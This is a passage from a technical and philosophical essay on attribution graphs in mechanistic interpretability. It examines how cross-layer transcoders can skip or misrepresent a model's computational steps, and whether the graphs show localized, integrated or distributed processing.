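Ameisen and colleagues point out that the merging also hid a process from the CLT's graph on the prompt about Zagreb and Copenhagen. In the graph from per-layer transcoders, Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, and Copenhagen and Denmark features then reinforced each other from layer to layer. If the original model also works this way, the CLT is mechanistically unfaithful on this prompt.

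Even without feedback between layers, two concepts can influence each other if both appear at several layers. Suppose that at each step the model adds half the current strength of "Denmark" to "Copenhagen", and vice versa.

| Layer | Copenhagen | Denmark | Copenhagen if Denmark stays at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.25 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1.75 | 1.625 | 1 |

A single CLT feature that reads "Copenhagen" at layer 1 could write all the later additions to both concepts and reconstruct every number in the first two columns. But its activation is fixed at layer 1, so later changes to "Denmark" can't affect it. If a researcher held "Denmark" at zero, the CLT would predict that "Copenhagen" still reaches 1.75, whereas in the model it would stay at 1. Only an intervention would reveal this mistake, because the reconstruction would be perfect.

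### A network with known steps

To compare a CLT with steps they knew for certain, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, built a tiny network by hand. It takes four inputs, each +1 or −1, and computes (*a* XOR *b*) AND (*c* XOR *d*). XOR is true when its two inputs differ. The network has two MLP layers and no attention. The first layer has four neurons:

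*e* = ReLU(*a* − *b* − 1), *f* = ReLU(*b* − *a* − 1),

*g* = ReLU(*c* − *d* − 1), *h* = ReLU(*d* − *c* − 1).

ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. If *a* is 1 and *b* is −1, then *e* is 1. In the reverse case *f* is 1, and if *a* and *b* are equal, both neurons are 0. The other pair of neurons does the same for *c* and *d*. The second layer has one neuron,

*i* = ReLU(*e* + *f* + *g* + *h* − 1),

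which is 1 only if both XORs are true. The network is a clear case of complex localization, since the first layer compares the pairs and the second combines the results.

Lange and colleagues trained transcoders on all 16 possible inputs. Per-layer transcoders recovered both steps, and the second layer's features read only *e*, *f*, *g* and *h*. The CLT also reconstructed both layers perfectly, but with enough sparsity pressure it never activated a feature that reads at the second layer. Instead, eight features that read the original inputs wrote the outputs of both layers.

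Four of these features each responded to one of the four inputs that make the whole expression true, and wrote both the intermediate results and the final answer. The other four detected a false XOR and cancelled the corresponding outputs. The CLT had replaced a two-step calculation with a lookup table. In the original network, the final answer depends only on *e*, *f*, *g* and *h*, and cutting the connection between the layers breaks the network, but the CLT shows no such dependence.

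A simplified feature shows how the shortcut works. Suppose its input is *z* = *a* − *b* + *c* − *d* and its threshold is 3. On the input (1, −1, 1, −1), *z* is 4, so the feature is active. On the other 15 inputs, *z* is at most 2, so the feature is inactive. If the active feature writes *z*/4 to *e*, *g* and *i*, all three get the correct value of 1 in a single step.

### Why training rewards the shortcut

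On that input, three neurons are active in the original network, so features that matched its steps would also need three. A single special-purpose feature replaces all three. CLT training favors this because it penalizes each active feature but adds little penalty for the extra layers a feature writes to.

Suppose a feature writes a vector of length *r* to each of *N* layers. The sparsity penalty uses the length of all these vectors joined into one, which is

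√(*r*² + *r*² + … + *r*²) = *r*√*N*.

A feature that writes to nine layers therefore adds at most three times as much to the penalty as a feature that writes to one. The CLTs of Zhuo and colleagues keep the features with the largest total output, so writing to more layers makes a feature more likely to be kept. A feature that writes equally to nine layers scores three times as high as a one-layer feature with the same activation.

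The shortcut is limited by the number of entries a lookup table needs. Each XOR can be true in two ways, so a table needs 4 entries for two XORs, 1,024 for ten and over a million for twenty. Inactive entries add nothing to the penalty, but they still take up space in a dictionary of fixed size. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that such tables may be infeasible for the more varied inputs of a real language model. Their argument is most plausible for a small set of common inputs.

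Per-layer transcoders have less freedom than CLTs to skip steps. Olah explains that a per-layer transcoder must get from a layer's true input to its true output with only one nonlinear step, which limits how far its method can differ from the model's. A CLT can reconstruct a late layer's output from what it read several layers earlier.

Even a transcoder for one layer can learn the wrong method. Olah trained transcoders to imitate a network that takes the absolute value of each number in a list, and made 5% of the training examples the same list, in which the first three numbers were 1 and the rest were 0. The transcoder learned a feature that recognized this list and produced the whole answer at once, and adjusted its other features so that they stayed off for it. The original network processed this list the same way as any other. This memorization required both repetition in the training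 data and a sparsity penalty.

A slight change to an input reveals the mistake. In the original network, lowering the second number from 1 to 0.9 leaves the first output at 1. If a feature detects the repeated example by adding up all three inputs, the same change would lower the first output.

*Sparse Transformer* (2026) provides a less contrived test, using a network whose true features the researchers knew. A transcoder reconstructed the network's output with only 1% error, but its features' output vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.709 with the true ones. A sparse autoencoder did worse, at 0.465. Transcoders can recover much of a network's structure, but they can still miss some of it when their reconstruction error is very small.

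### Evidence from language models

If CLTs take shortcuts in real models, they should rely disproportionately on features that read at early layers. Lange and colleagues trained cross-layer and per-layer transcoders on GPT-2, with 10,000 features per layer and an average of about 12 to 15 active in each layer. In the CLT, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. The per-layer transcoders, also trained together on a combined loss, had similar numbers of active features across layers.

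They also built graphs for Gemma-2-2B from memorized passages, invented prompts and ordinary sentences, then added up the positive contributions to the top output from each layer's features. With per-layer transcoders, the total grew steadily from the first layer to the last. With a cross-layer transcoder, nearly all of the total came from features in the first two layers.

This evidence is suggestive but indirect, as Lange and colleagues acknowledge. When a model actually repeats a concept for twenty layers, a CLT will correctly assign all the repetitions to one early feature, which would produce the same imbalance without skipping any step. The two transcoders for Gemma also came from different training projects, so other differences between them may have contributed.

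The results for Qwen3-8B-Base are more mixed. In the CLT that Zhuo and colleagues trained, layer 3 had an average of 13.8 active features, although its output is easy to reconstruct. They connect this to the low penalty for writing to later layers. But the number of active features still peaked in the middle of the model, and between layers 5 and 27 it had a correlation of 0.85 with how hard each layer was to reconstruct. Early features probably do some extra work in this CLT, but most of the computation has not moved into the first layers.

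Researchers had already partly worked out how GPT-2 handles dates, so the mechanism they found can be compared with what a CLT shows. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", the model should continue with a number above 11. Hanna, Liu and Variengien had found neurons that suppress years before the one in the prompt and promote later ones, whatever the starting year. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* applied a CLT with about 590,000 features to the same task. The feature with the most influence on the answer "18" promoted large numbers regardless of the starting year, so it could promote 62 even when the starting year ended in 90. The CLT also relied on narrow features, such as the one described earlier that was active only for years ending close to 11.

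The CLT found relevant features but replaced a general comparison with a fixed preference and a set of special cases, much like the lookup table in the toy network. However, Goodfire selected the features from a graph for one starting year, so a broader search might have found features that make the comparison more generally.

### The MIT licence

The two kinds of transcoder differ most clearly on a passage from the MIT software licence that Gemma-2-2B has memorized. After the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", the model predicts "sell" with a probability close to 100%. Lange and colleagues traced this prediction with both kinds.

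The graph built with per-layer transcoders has one group of late features that promotes any form of "sell" and another that promotes present-tense verbs in lists. The second group connects directly to the earlier verbs in the passage. In this graph, the model combines its general knowledge of grammar with a small correction from memory.

The verb features were also active outside the licence, appearing in the expected places on 11 of 20 new prompts with lists of present-tense verbs and on none of 20 control prompts. Reversing these features at moderate strength changed the model's prediction from "sell" to "selling". In an invented licence, the same intervention produced words such as "publishing" and "printing".

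The CLT had no counterpart to these features. It had features for "sell" and one that was active at the commas in this list, but these were connected mainly to features in the first two layers. Those early features identified individual tokens or were active on almost any text. The graph represents the model as only looking up a memorized continuation.

The interventions favour the first explanation, but less strongly than they might seem to. The researchers reversed features in layers 22 and 25, and layer 25 is the model's last. Reversing a feature that promotes present-tense verbs this close to the output will change the verb's form almost automatically. The result therefore shows that these features affect grammar, but not that the model arrived at "sell" through the earlier steps in the graph.

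The CLT's account could also be correct, since the ground truth is unknown. Lange and colleagues allow that Gemma may retrieve the licence from memory and that the intermediate structure may be an artifact of the per-layer transcoders. Per-layer transcoders are not a reliable standard, because the one that Shabalin and Piotrowski tested imitated the original layer's responses mostly through features that match single neurons. Checking whether the verb features match neurons would be a useful next step.

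Olah's experiment suggests a reason to doubt the CLT in this case. The MIT licence appears in a lot of software, so a transcoder's training data may contain it many times. Sparsity then favors a feature that recognizes the passage and produces the answer, even if the model uses a more general method. Lange also reports that CLTs do badly on memorized sequences, which is unexpected if they capture memorization well. So far nobody has explained this result.

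### What faithfulness should require

Online commenters disagreed about whether the toy network showed a real failure. One proposed testing inputs other than +1 and −1, arguing that unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions about unusual inputs. The simplified lookup table fails such a test. If *a* is 1.4, *b* is −1.4, and *c* and *d* are both 1, the original network gives *e* = 1.8 and *i* = 0.8. None of the four lookup features reaches its threshold of 3, so the table gives 0.

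Lange replied that faithfulness requires more than correct predictions on new inputs. Two programs could multiply any pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method children learn at school. Their outputs would always match, but a description of how one program works would be wrong for the other.

Another commenter noted that a single MLP layer could perform the whole toy task and asked whether the missing step mattered. It matters for localizing subtasks, because the lookup table assigns the final decision to the first layer, while in the network a neuron in the second layer computes it. The lookup table is still good enough for predicting outputs as long as the inputs are +1 or −1. Complex localization therefore requires Lange's stricter standard, which researchers can apply by intervening on the intermediate results, without having to find unusual inputs.

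A score based on behaviour alone can also favour the wrong circuit. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared circuits of equal size by how well they preserved a model's behaviour when the researchers replaced everything outside the circuit. In one group of automatically discovered circuits, this score got 24.4% of comparisons wrong when the replacements came from other inputs and 46.2%, close to the 50% expected by chance, when they were averages.

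### Proposed remedies

Lange and colleagues suggested changing the penalty to use the sum of the lengths of a feature's decoder vectors. Writing to nine layers would then count nine times as much as writing to one, instead of three times. They considered this the most promising remedy but had not tested it. One commenter who tried it on CLTs for Qwen 3 saw little change in how active features were spread across layers. The tanh function may explain this, since it limits the penalty for any one feature regardless of how the lengths are combined.

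A stricter option is to let each feature write only to the next few layers. With 80 layers and a limit of five, a CLT would need at most 400 decoder matrices instead of 3,240, so training would also take less compute. A feature could no longer skip most of the model, but it could still skip a step within its five layers. The limit would also split a concept that persists for 20 layers into several features.

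Olah's remedy is to train the transcoder to respond to small changes as the original layer does, by adding a penalty for differences between their Jacobians:

‖*J*_MLP − *J*_transcoder‖².

Computing the full Jacobians would take a lot of computation, but researchers can estimate the difference between them by comparing how the two networks respond to small random changes. In the absolute-value experiment, matching the Jacobians this way removed the memorized feature but left some of the others slightly distorted. Olah doubts that a perfect match is desirable in a language model. When neurons help represent several concepts, the layer's Jacobian also includes responses that are side effects of superposition, and a transcoder should not have to copy them.

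Training a transcoder to match the model's final predictions does not address the problem. When Lindsey and colleagues fine-tuned transcoders for GPT-2 in this way, the replacement model's predictions improved but the replacement score did not. Matching the output also does not train the transcoder to use the model's own intermediate steps.

Researchers can directly test a suspected step in a particular graph by blocking the information that passes from one layer to the next, as Lange and colleagues recommend. The behaviour should continue if the later layer only repeats a concept, but fail if that layer uses the earlier result to compute something new. In the Copenhagen example, researchers could suppress "Denmark" in the middle layers of the original model and check whether "Copenhagen" then becomes weaker.

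### Simpler localization than the model has

The shortcuts can change which category an explanation seems to fit. On the input (1, −1, 1, −1), the toy network compares two pairs and then combines the results, but a graph from the CLT would have a single feature between the inputs and the answer, so complex localization would look like direct localization. If Copenhagen and Denmark reinforce each other in the 18-layer model, its CLT graph makes an integrated process look like a one-way sequence.

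Because CLT training favours direct routes, the presence of an intermediate step in the graph is more informative than its absence. The Texas features between "Dallas" and "Austin" appear despite this bias, and the experiment that swaps them for California features supports the view that the original model uses them. The direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin" is harder to interpret, because either Haiku or the CLT may have memorized the pair.

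## Arguments for classing the graphs as localization, integration or distributed processing

Nobody can classify a model's computation from its attribution graph alone, because a cross-layer transcoder can make an integrated process look like a one-way sequence. The classification also depends on experiments and on what counts as a part of a network. Philosophers have begun to work on the question of parts. Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that researchers should study complex trained networks the way biologists study organisms. Rabiza, in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, also applies decomposition and localization to neural networks. Both papers mainly use examples older than attribution graphs, and neither settles which of Bechtel and Richardson's categories fits the graphs.

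The graphs might describe complex localizations, integrated systems, or distributed processing in terms of parts. They might also describe only the transcoder, and so would not show which category fits the language model.

### The case for complex localization

On the Dallas question, researchers can name the subtasks, such as identifying the state and selecting its capital. Groups of features perform these subtasks, and later groups use the results of earlier ones. Changing a group in the original model changes the answer as the group's label predicts, and no signal runs backward within a forward pass. The processing therefore meets the definition of complex localization.

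Kästner and Crook's account supports much of this argument. In their view, engineers need not have specified the part that performs a sub-function. Their main example is a circuit of curve detectors in InceptionV1, an image classifier. Cammarata, Olah and colleagues traced this circuit through five layers and about 50,000 parameters. Units that respond to simple striped patterns feed units for lines and early curves, which feed the curve detectors. The team showed the detectors artificial curves with various colours and fills to rule out that the detectors recognized particular curved objects.

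The team then set the weights of a blank network by hand, following their description of the circuit, and its responses closely resembled those of the trained detectors. Philosophers call this recomposition. It tests the whole sequence at once, because the hand-built circuit will not work if the description omits a necessary step. For Haiku's addition, researchers could build the ones-digit and magnitude paths by hand and check whether damaging them causes the same mistakes as it does in Haiku.

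The argument for complex localization also requires that the parts interact only in limited ways, and the evidence for this is weaker. Researchers held attention fixed in the addition and Dallas experiments. Birardi and Paulo let it change, and most of their swaps between states still worked. This shows that the groups keep their effects when attention can change, but it doesn't rule out interactions between them. The conclusion also applies only to the minority of prompts with satisfying graphs.

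### Whether a part has to be compact

Another premise is that a group of features counts as a part. *Getting over Atomism*, by the philosopher Daniel Burnston, begins from the view that biological systems have parts "which can be distinguished spatially". A feature is a direction that thousands of neurons may contribute to, so on a strict reading it is not a part.

Interpretability researchers use the word "localization" more broadly. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, has two tracks named for localization. One is for locating the connections and components, such as attention heads, that matter most for a task. The other compares methods, such as sparse autoencoders, for finding a variable inside a hidden vector, where it might be represented as a direction.

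Compactness is useful in the brain because most connections between neurons are short, so neurons that are close together are likely to interact strongly, which is Simon's condition for belonging to the same subsystem. A surgeon or an electrode can also reach a compact region whose function is unknown. Neither reason applies to a transformer. Engineers could reorder the neurons in an MLP layer, along with their weights, and the model would compute the same thing. Rabiza points out that neural networks usually run as matrix operations rather than on physical nodes, so even a single neuron need not have its own physical location. If localization required spatial compactness, no neural network could contain a localized function, whatever experiments showed.

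A more reasonable requirement is that a part consist of a few neurons. Each neuron applies its nonlinear function separately, which distinguishes neurons from arbitrary combinations of them. The roughly 200 neurons that control verb agreement in Llama would meet this requirement, but most features spread over many neurons would not. However, later layers read directions in the residual stream rather than individual neurons, and many neurons can write to the same direction. A direction can therefore affect later computation even if no small group of neurons corresponds to it.

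Burnston's main example from neuroscience shows why directions may be needed. Neuroscientists long thought that cells in MT, a visual area, represented motion, but 94% of them also respond to depth. Researchers sometimes divide a multifunctional area into smaller populations of cells, which may be interspersed, but this does not work if the same cells do both jobs. However, the cells' responses to motion and depth are statistically independent, so a researcher could look for two separate directions in their joint activity. Burnston concludes instead that the area has several functions and that context determines which one it performs. The two descriptions are compatible, since directions could carry the information while context determines which information the rest of the brain uses.

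Williams and colleagues note that researchers use the word "feature" both for something inside a model, such as a direction in the residual stream, and for what it represents, such as the state of Texas. Philosophers call the first the vehicle and the second the content. Localization is a claim about vehicles, so a convincing label for a feature's content is not enough to support it. In the study of line breaking, for instance, ten features had sensible labels for ranges of character counts, but the better-supported vehicle was a six-dimensional space containing all of them.

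Directions can therefore be parts. But compactness also restricts what researchers may call a part, and without it they need some other restriction.

### Whether localization in directions is trivial

A space with thousands of dimensions contains infinitely many directions, and a determined researcher could find one to support almost any claim. On the Dallas prompt, for example, the residual stream at the final position after the last layer is a single vector that alone determines the prediction. A researcher could call its direction a part and assign the whole task to it. Removing the vector would destroy the answer, and replacing it with the corresponding vector from the Oakland prompt would make the model output "Sacramento". This direct localization would pass a swap experiment, but it would not explain how the model produces the answer.

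This localization does not tie the vector to a subtask. The vector carries everything the model has computed for the next word, so replacing it changes the whole prediction. The Texas features give stronger evidence for localization because swapping them changes the state but keeps the request for a capital. An intervention therefore supports localization when it changes one thing and leaves others unchanged, and when researchers can predict the new result from the part's proposed task.

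Stability rules out another kind of trivial part, a direction constructed for a single prompt. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare features to subatomic particles, which physicists also posit to explain what they can see. They connect understanding with compression, which means accounting for many observations with a short description. If every prompt needed its own features, the list of features would grow as fast as the list of prompts and compress nothing. A feature that helps add 6 and 9 in an arithmetic problem, a journal citation and a table of measurements does compress, because it helps explain the model's behavior in all three.

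Stability is not sufficient either. Researchers get the same average direction of a layer's activity each time they compute it, but this doesn't mean the average performs a subtask. Localization in directions is a meaningful claim when a direction recurs and interventions on it also have specific, predictable effects.

Many features in current dictionaries do not reappear when the dictionary is trained with another seed. The evidence for the Texas features comes more from interventions than from stability across seeds. Attribution graphs therefore mix well-supported parts with units that may exist only in one dictionary.

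### The case for an integrated system

Even if there is good evidence for each part, the parts may not form a complex localization, because one part may change how another works. In the jailbreak example, features at the start of a sentence affected whether Haiku refused, but only when researchers let attention change in response. In other experiments, different groups of features had different effects. If the parts have distinct tasks and also modulate one another, the model is an integrated system.

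This argument avoids a false choice between fully isolated streams of processing and an extreme holism in which every component contributes to everything the system does. Bechtel identified this choice in the work of Guy van Orden and colleagues, who, in their critique of double dissociations, took localization to require full isolation and offered extreme holism as the alternative. Given only these options, any sign of interaction seems to count in favour of holism. Bechtel replied that integrated systems, with their weak modularity, lie between the two.

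Even the connections that make the visual system interactive show signs of specialization. Backward connections begin and end in different layers of the cortex from forward ones. Bechtel takes this as one reason to think they perform a different task, rather than just blending the activity of all the areas.

Bechtel later used small-world networks to define weak modularity more precisely in *Referring to localized cognitive operations in parts of dynamically active brains*. Two quantities describe such a network. The clustering coefficient of a node is the share of possible connections between its neighbours that exist. The characteristic path length is the average number of connections on the shortest route between two nodes.

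| Network | Clustering | Typical path | Room for specialized clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular lattice | High | Long | Yes |
| Random | Low | Short | Little |
| Fully connected | High | Short | Little |
| Small-world | High | Short | Yes |

In a lattice, every node connects only to its neighbours. Replacing a small share of these connections with random long-distance ones greatly shortens the paths between nodes but leaves most of the clusters intact. Sporns and Zwi found this combination of short paths and clusters in maps of the macaque and cat cortex. The clusters can specialize, while the long connections allow distant activity to modulate them. For example, MT helps detect motion, but rhythms from the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain, affect this process. At 10 cycles per second, thalamic neurons relay information to and from the cortex, while at 6 they draw cortical neurons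 into a shared rhythm. Bechtel concludes that assigning motion detection to MT is a good start, but that researchers must then find out what modulates it.

These measures would be easy to misapply to attribution graphs. The residual stream gives early features a direct route to later ones, so paths are short by design. A pruned graph can also have nearly half of all possible edges, so its clustering will probably be high too. Even a fully connected network has short paths and high clustering, though it has no specialized clusters. To show small-world organization, researchers would have to account for edge strength and compare the graph with random graphs of the same density.

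The brain's development also gives a reason to expect specialized parts in a trained network. Bechtel argues that parts arise more often when regions of an initially uniform system specialize than when a system is assembled from stable pieces, as in Simon's account. In a simulation by Gong and van Leeuwen, units that oscillated by themselves dropped connections to units that were out of step with them and formed connections to those that were in step. A random network developed small-world organization this way without any task to perform. Training changes a language model's weights by a different process, so this shows only that starting with a complete network does not rule out specialization.

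In *Decomposing complexity*, White (2016) questions the importance that Bechtel and Richardson give to feedback. White studied biochemical pathways and argued that what matters is whether local causal laws, which describe how a part responds to its immediate causes, stay the same in different contexts. When they do, scientists can study the parts separately and work out how the whole behaves, even if it contains feedback loops. Studying isolated parts will mislead scientists if the laws change with context, even when the system has no loops.

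Whether parts behave consistently is a useful criterion for a transformer because there is no feedback between layers within a pass. Neurons and attention heads meet it almost automatically because their weights are fixed after training, so they follow the same rule on every prompt. It is harder to tell whether larger parts with subtasks also behave consistently. The features that attention heads compare, such as "red" and "banana", do not behave consistently, because the effect of each depends on the other. The same computation can therefore look like complex localization or integration, depending partly on which parts are chosen.

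Burnston allows a part's function to change with context. *Getting over Atomism* criticizes the assumption that researchers must describe each part's function with little reference to the rest of the system and then use these descriptions to explain the whole. On Burnston's weaker view, a system is decomposable if researchers can say what each part does in a given context, and if different parts vary in different ways as the context changes. Attribution graphs suit this view because each covers a single prompt.

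However, treating every prompt as a separate context would produce a collection of unrelated decompositions. To avoid this, Burnston proposes finding out which changes of context alter a part's function. MT represents depth in both moving and stationary scenes, so neuroscientists can expect it to do so in a new scene of either kind. Similarly, the lookup feature for 6 and 9 performed the same task across very different texts. Researchers have shown such consistency for only a few features.

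The integrated view fits what is known about attention better than complex localization does, but it is harder to refute because almost any amount of interaction seems compatible with it. Two results would count against it. If features had the same effects whether or not attention could change in response, there would be little modulation, and complex localization would be enough. If a feature's effects varied so much between prompts that we could not recognize any task it performed, it would no longer make sense to describe the parts as having distinct tasks.

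### The case for distributed processing

A sceptic can accept every experimental result and still conclude that the model processes information in a distributed way and that the parts exist only in the graph. Features are patterns over many units. Their boundaries change with the size of the dictionary, the sparsity penalty and sometimes the random seed, and researchers draw new supernodes for each prompt.

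Words such as "circuit" and "wiring diagram" make this objection more pressing, because an electrical circuit's components exist before anyone draws them and its wires stay in place when the signal changes. In an attribution graph, however, the supernodes depend on researchers' choices, and many of the edges depend on the attention weights of one run. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) says that the graphs "(partially) reveal the steps a model took internally". "Partially" refers to how many of the steps a graph includes, but the sceptic doubts that the included steps belong to separate parts.

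A pattern spread over many units can still have its own task, so the instability of features is better evidence against localization than the fact that they span many units. But some features are much less stable than others. A sceptic would have to show that no part's role can be understood separately from the other parts to establish that processing is distributed in the strong sense.

In *Constraints on localization and decomposition as explanatory strategies in the biological sciences*, Silberstein and Chemero (2013) argue that neuroscience already contains explanations of this kind. They define mechanistic explanation by localization and decomposition, and argue that some explanations in systems neuroscience violate both. Philosophers must then either widen the definition of mechanistic explanation or accept counterexamples to it. In their 2012 draft, Silberstein and Chemero add that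 these explanations violate localization and decomposition on any non-trivial reading of the terms.

*Getting over Atomism* reports Silberstein and Chemero's view that, in these cases, a network's overall shape and dynamics explain its behaviour. Charles Rathkopf makes a related argument using betweenness centrality, which measures how many of the shortest routes in a network pass through a given node. This measure can help explain traffic patterns without any information about individual drivers. All three accept that some systems are simple enough to explain by their parts.

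Attribution graphs are networks, but they do not explain behaviour in this way. Without its labels, the Dallas graph would still show which nodes influence one another, but nobody could use it to predict that swapping in certain features would produce "Sacramento". That prediction depends on knowing that one group of features represents Texas and another represents California. The explanation in this example therefore depends largely on the roles of particular parts, which counts against the sceptic.

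Other behaviours may suit the sceptic's view better. On two of the three agent-memory tasks, removing the most recurrent features did little or no more damage than removing random ones. Researchers also tend to publish the graphs they can understand. Simon anticipated this bias when he suggested, in a passage Bechtel quotes, that complex systems without a hierarchy of parts may largely escape our observation and understanding. Attribution graphs can therefore succeed on some prompts even if processing is strongly distributed on many others.

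A follow-up chapter, *Constraints on Localization and Decomposition as Explanatory Strategies in the Biological Sciences 2.0*, restates the argument as a dilemma. Mechanistic explanation fails for many complex systems if it requires localization and decomposition, but it may become trivially broad if philosophers drop that requirement. Defenders of integration face a version of this problem when they count scattered, context-dependent patterns as parts.

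Researchers can keep a broad notion of localization from becoming trivial by stating in advance what would count as failure. Labelled groups should produce their predicted answers more often than random features do, and removing the supposedly important features should do more damage than removing others. The results on agent memory show that real cases can fail such a test. A broad notion of localization is therefore informative if researchers report the failures and do not keep redrawing the groups until one succeeds.

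### The graph as a model of a proxy

All three classifications assume that the graph describes the language model. But the graph's feature nodes belong to a transcoder, and Ameisen and colleagues describe their method as tracing steps in a "replacement model". Since a replacement can produce the language model's outputs by different steps, one could argue that Bechtel and Richardson's categories apply only to the replacement.

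The replacement model is easy to classify. It looks much like a complex localization because its designers made it sequential and additive, so we learn little about the language model by classifying it.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish behavioural faithfulness, in which an explanation gives the same outputs as a model, from explanatory faithfulness, in which it also follows the model's internal steps. Suppose an explanation implies activations *s*ᵢ at layer *i*, and the model's real activations there are *x*ᵢ. The explanation has explanatory faithfulness to the extent that *s*ᵢ closely matches *x*ᵢ at every layer, over some range of inputs.

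Matching activations is not enough, however. The local replacement model would pass this test even with random features, and so would the cross-layer transcoder that skipped a step in the hand-built XOR network. A stricter test would make the same change to the explanation and the model, and require *s*ᵢ and *x*ᵢ to still match afterward.

The 18-layer model's replacement did only moderately well on a test of this kind, so it is related to the original model but an imperfect guide to it. The claim that the categories apply only to the replacement is too strong where interventions on the original model succeed. For example, Haiku itself answered "Sacramento" when researchers swapped in the California features. But the claim is right about nodes and edges that nobody has tested this way, which make up most of a typical graph.

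A transcoder only approximates the network, whereas the network's equations determine every number the hardware computes, apart from small rounding errors. The two cases therefore differ, even if the network can also be called a proxy for the hardware that runs it. Rabiza accepts that descriptions of neural networks omit physical details and calls them mechanism sketches for that reason.

Philosophers also disagree about whether there is one correct decomposition for a proxy to match. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a model has a unique "ur-explanation", an idealized account of its behaviour in terms of the structures it has learned. Williams and colleagues reject the idea of one true decomposition. They point out that biologists study ecosystems, organisms, organs and cells without treating only one of these levels as real. By the same reasoning, a small dictionary with one general feature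 and a large one with several narrower features might both be useful, so feature splitting need not be an error.

This pluralism makes it easier to accept that features change with dictionary size, but it doesn't make all graphs equally good. The two graphs for the memorized MIT licence differ in mechanism as well as detail, because one implies that the model uses general grammar and the other that it only looks up the next word. Interventions could show that one graph is wrong, or that the model uses both mechanisms.

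### Decomposing parameters instead of activations

Another response to the proxy problem is to divide up the model's own weights. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* does this for a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. It writes each weight matrix *W* as a sum of simple matrices, called subcomponents, plus a remainder:

*W* = Σᵢ *u*ᵢ *v*ᵢᵀ + Δ.

Each subcomponent reads from one direction, *v*ᵢ, and writes to another, *u*ᵢ. Like an error node, the remainder Δ contains whatever the subcomponents miss. But Δ is a matrix, not a recorded constant, so researchers can compute how its output would change if its input changed.

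A second network estimates how necessary each subcomponent is at each token, from 0 to 1. If the estimate is 0, setting that subcomponent to any strength between zero and full should not affect the model's output. The same should hold for every combination of unnecessary subcomponents. If two subcomponents cancel each other, removing both changes nothing, which could make both look unnecessary, but removing only one changes the output. Training therefore searches for the combinations that change the output most.

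The method produced about 10,000 subcomponents that the model uses, with an average of 205 necessary at each token. Raising the number available from half to four times the original did not increase the number in use, whereas transcoders used more features as their dictionaries grew. This suggests that parameter decomposition largely avoids feature splitting. In the attention layers, most of the subcomponents that help compute attention scores have weights in all six heads of their layer, including one that responds to the word "it". A subtask can therefore be localized in a parameter component even if it is distributed over heads.

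The resulting description is far from complete. When the model ran with only the subcomponents judged necessary, its loss rose from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02, a level the original model reached after about 8% to 12% of its training compute. Damaging combinations found by a 20-step search changed the output moderately, but those found by a 160-step search made it almost unrelated to the original. Some subcomponents that seem unnecessary must therefore matter in certain combinations, although *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* argues that a good decomposition need not withstand every such search.

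Triviality is a problem here too, because a single large component containing the whole model would count as a perfectly faithful decomposition. To prevent this, the method limits each subcomponent to one reading and one writing direction and penalizes those that are necessary too often. It also assumes that a network does not use all its mechanisms on every input. Like a transcoder's sparsity penalty, these choices favour the separate parts that localization needs. The method's advantage is that its strict removal test can expose a bad division. If unrelated tasks depended on the same weights throughout the model, few subcomponents would be safe to remove.

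Parts taken from the model's own weights can still depend on one another. Leaving aside an adjustment for the distance between tokens, the score an attention head gives to a pair of positions is

score = Σᵢ Σⱼ (*v*ᵢ · *x*) (*u*ᵢ · *u*ⱼ) (*v*ⱼ · *z*),

where *x* and *z* are the inputs at the two positions, *i* runs over the subcomponents that read *x*, and *j* over those that read *z*. For this head, *u*ᵢ and *u*ⱼ include only the entries that belong to it. As with pairs of features, each term is a product, so neither subcomponent contributes without the other. Decomposing the parameters removes the proxy but leaves open whether the parts form a complex localization or an integrated system.
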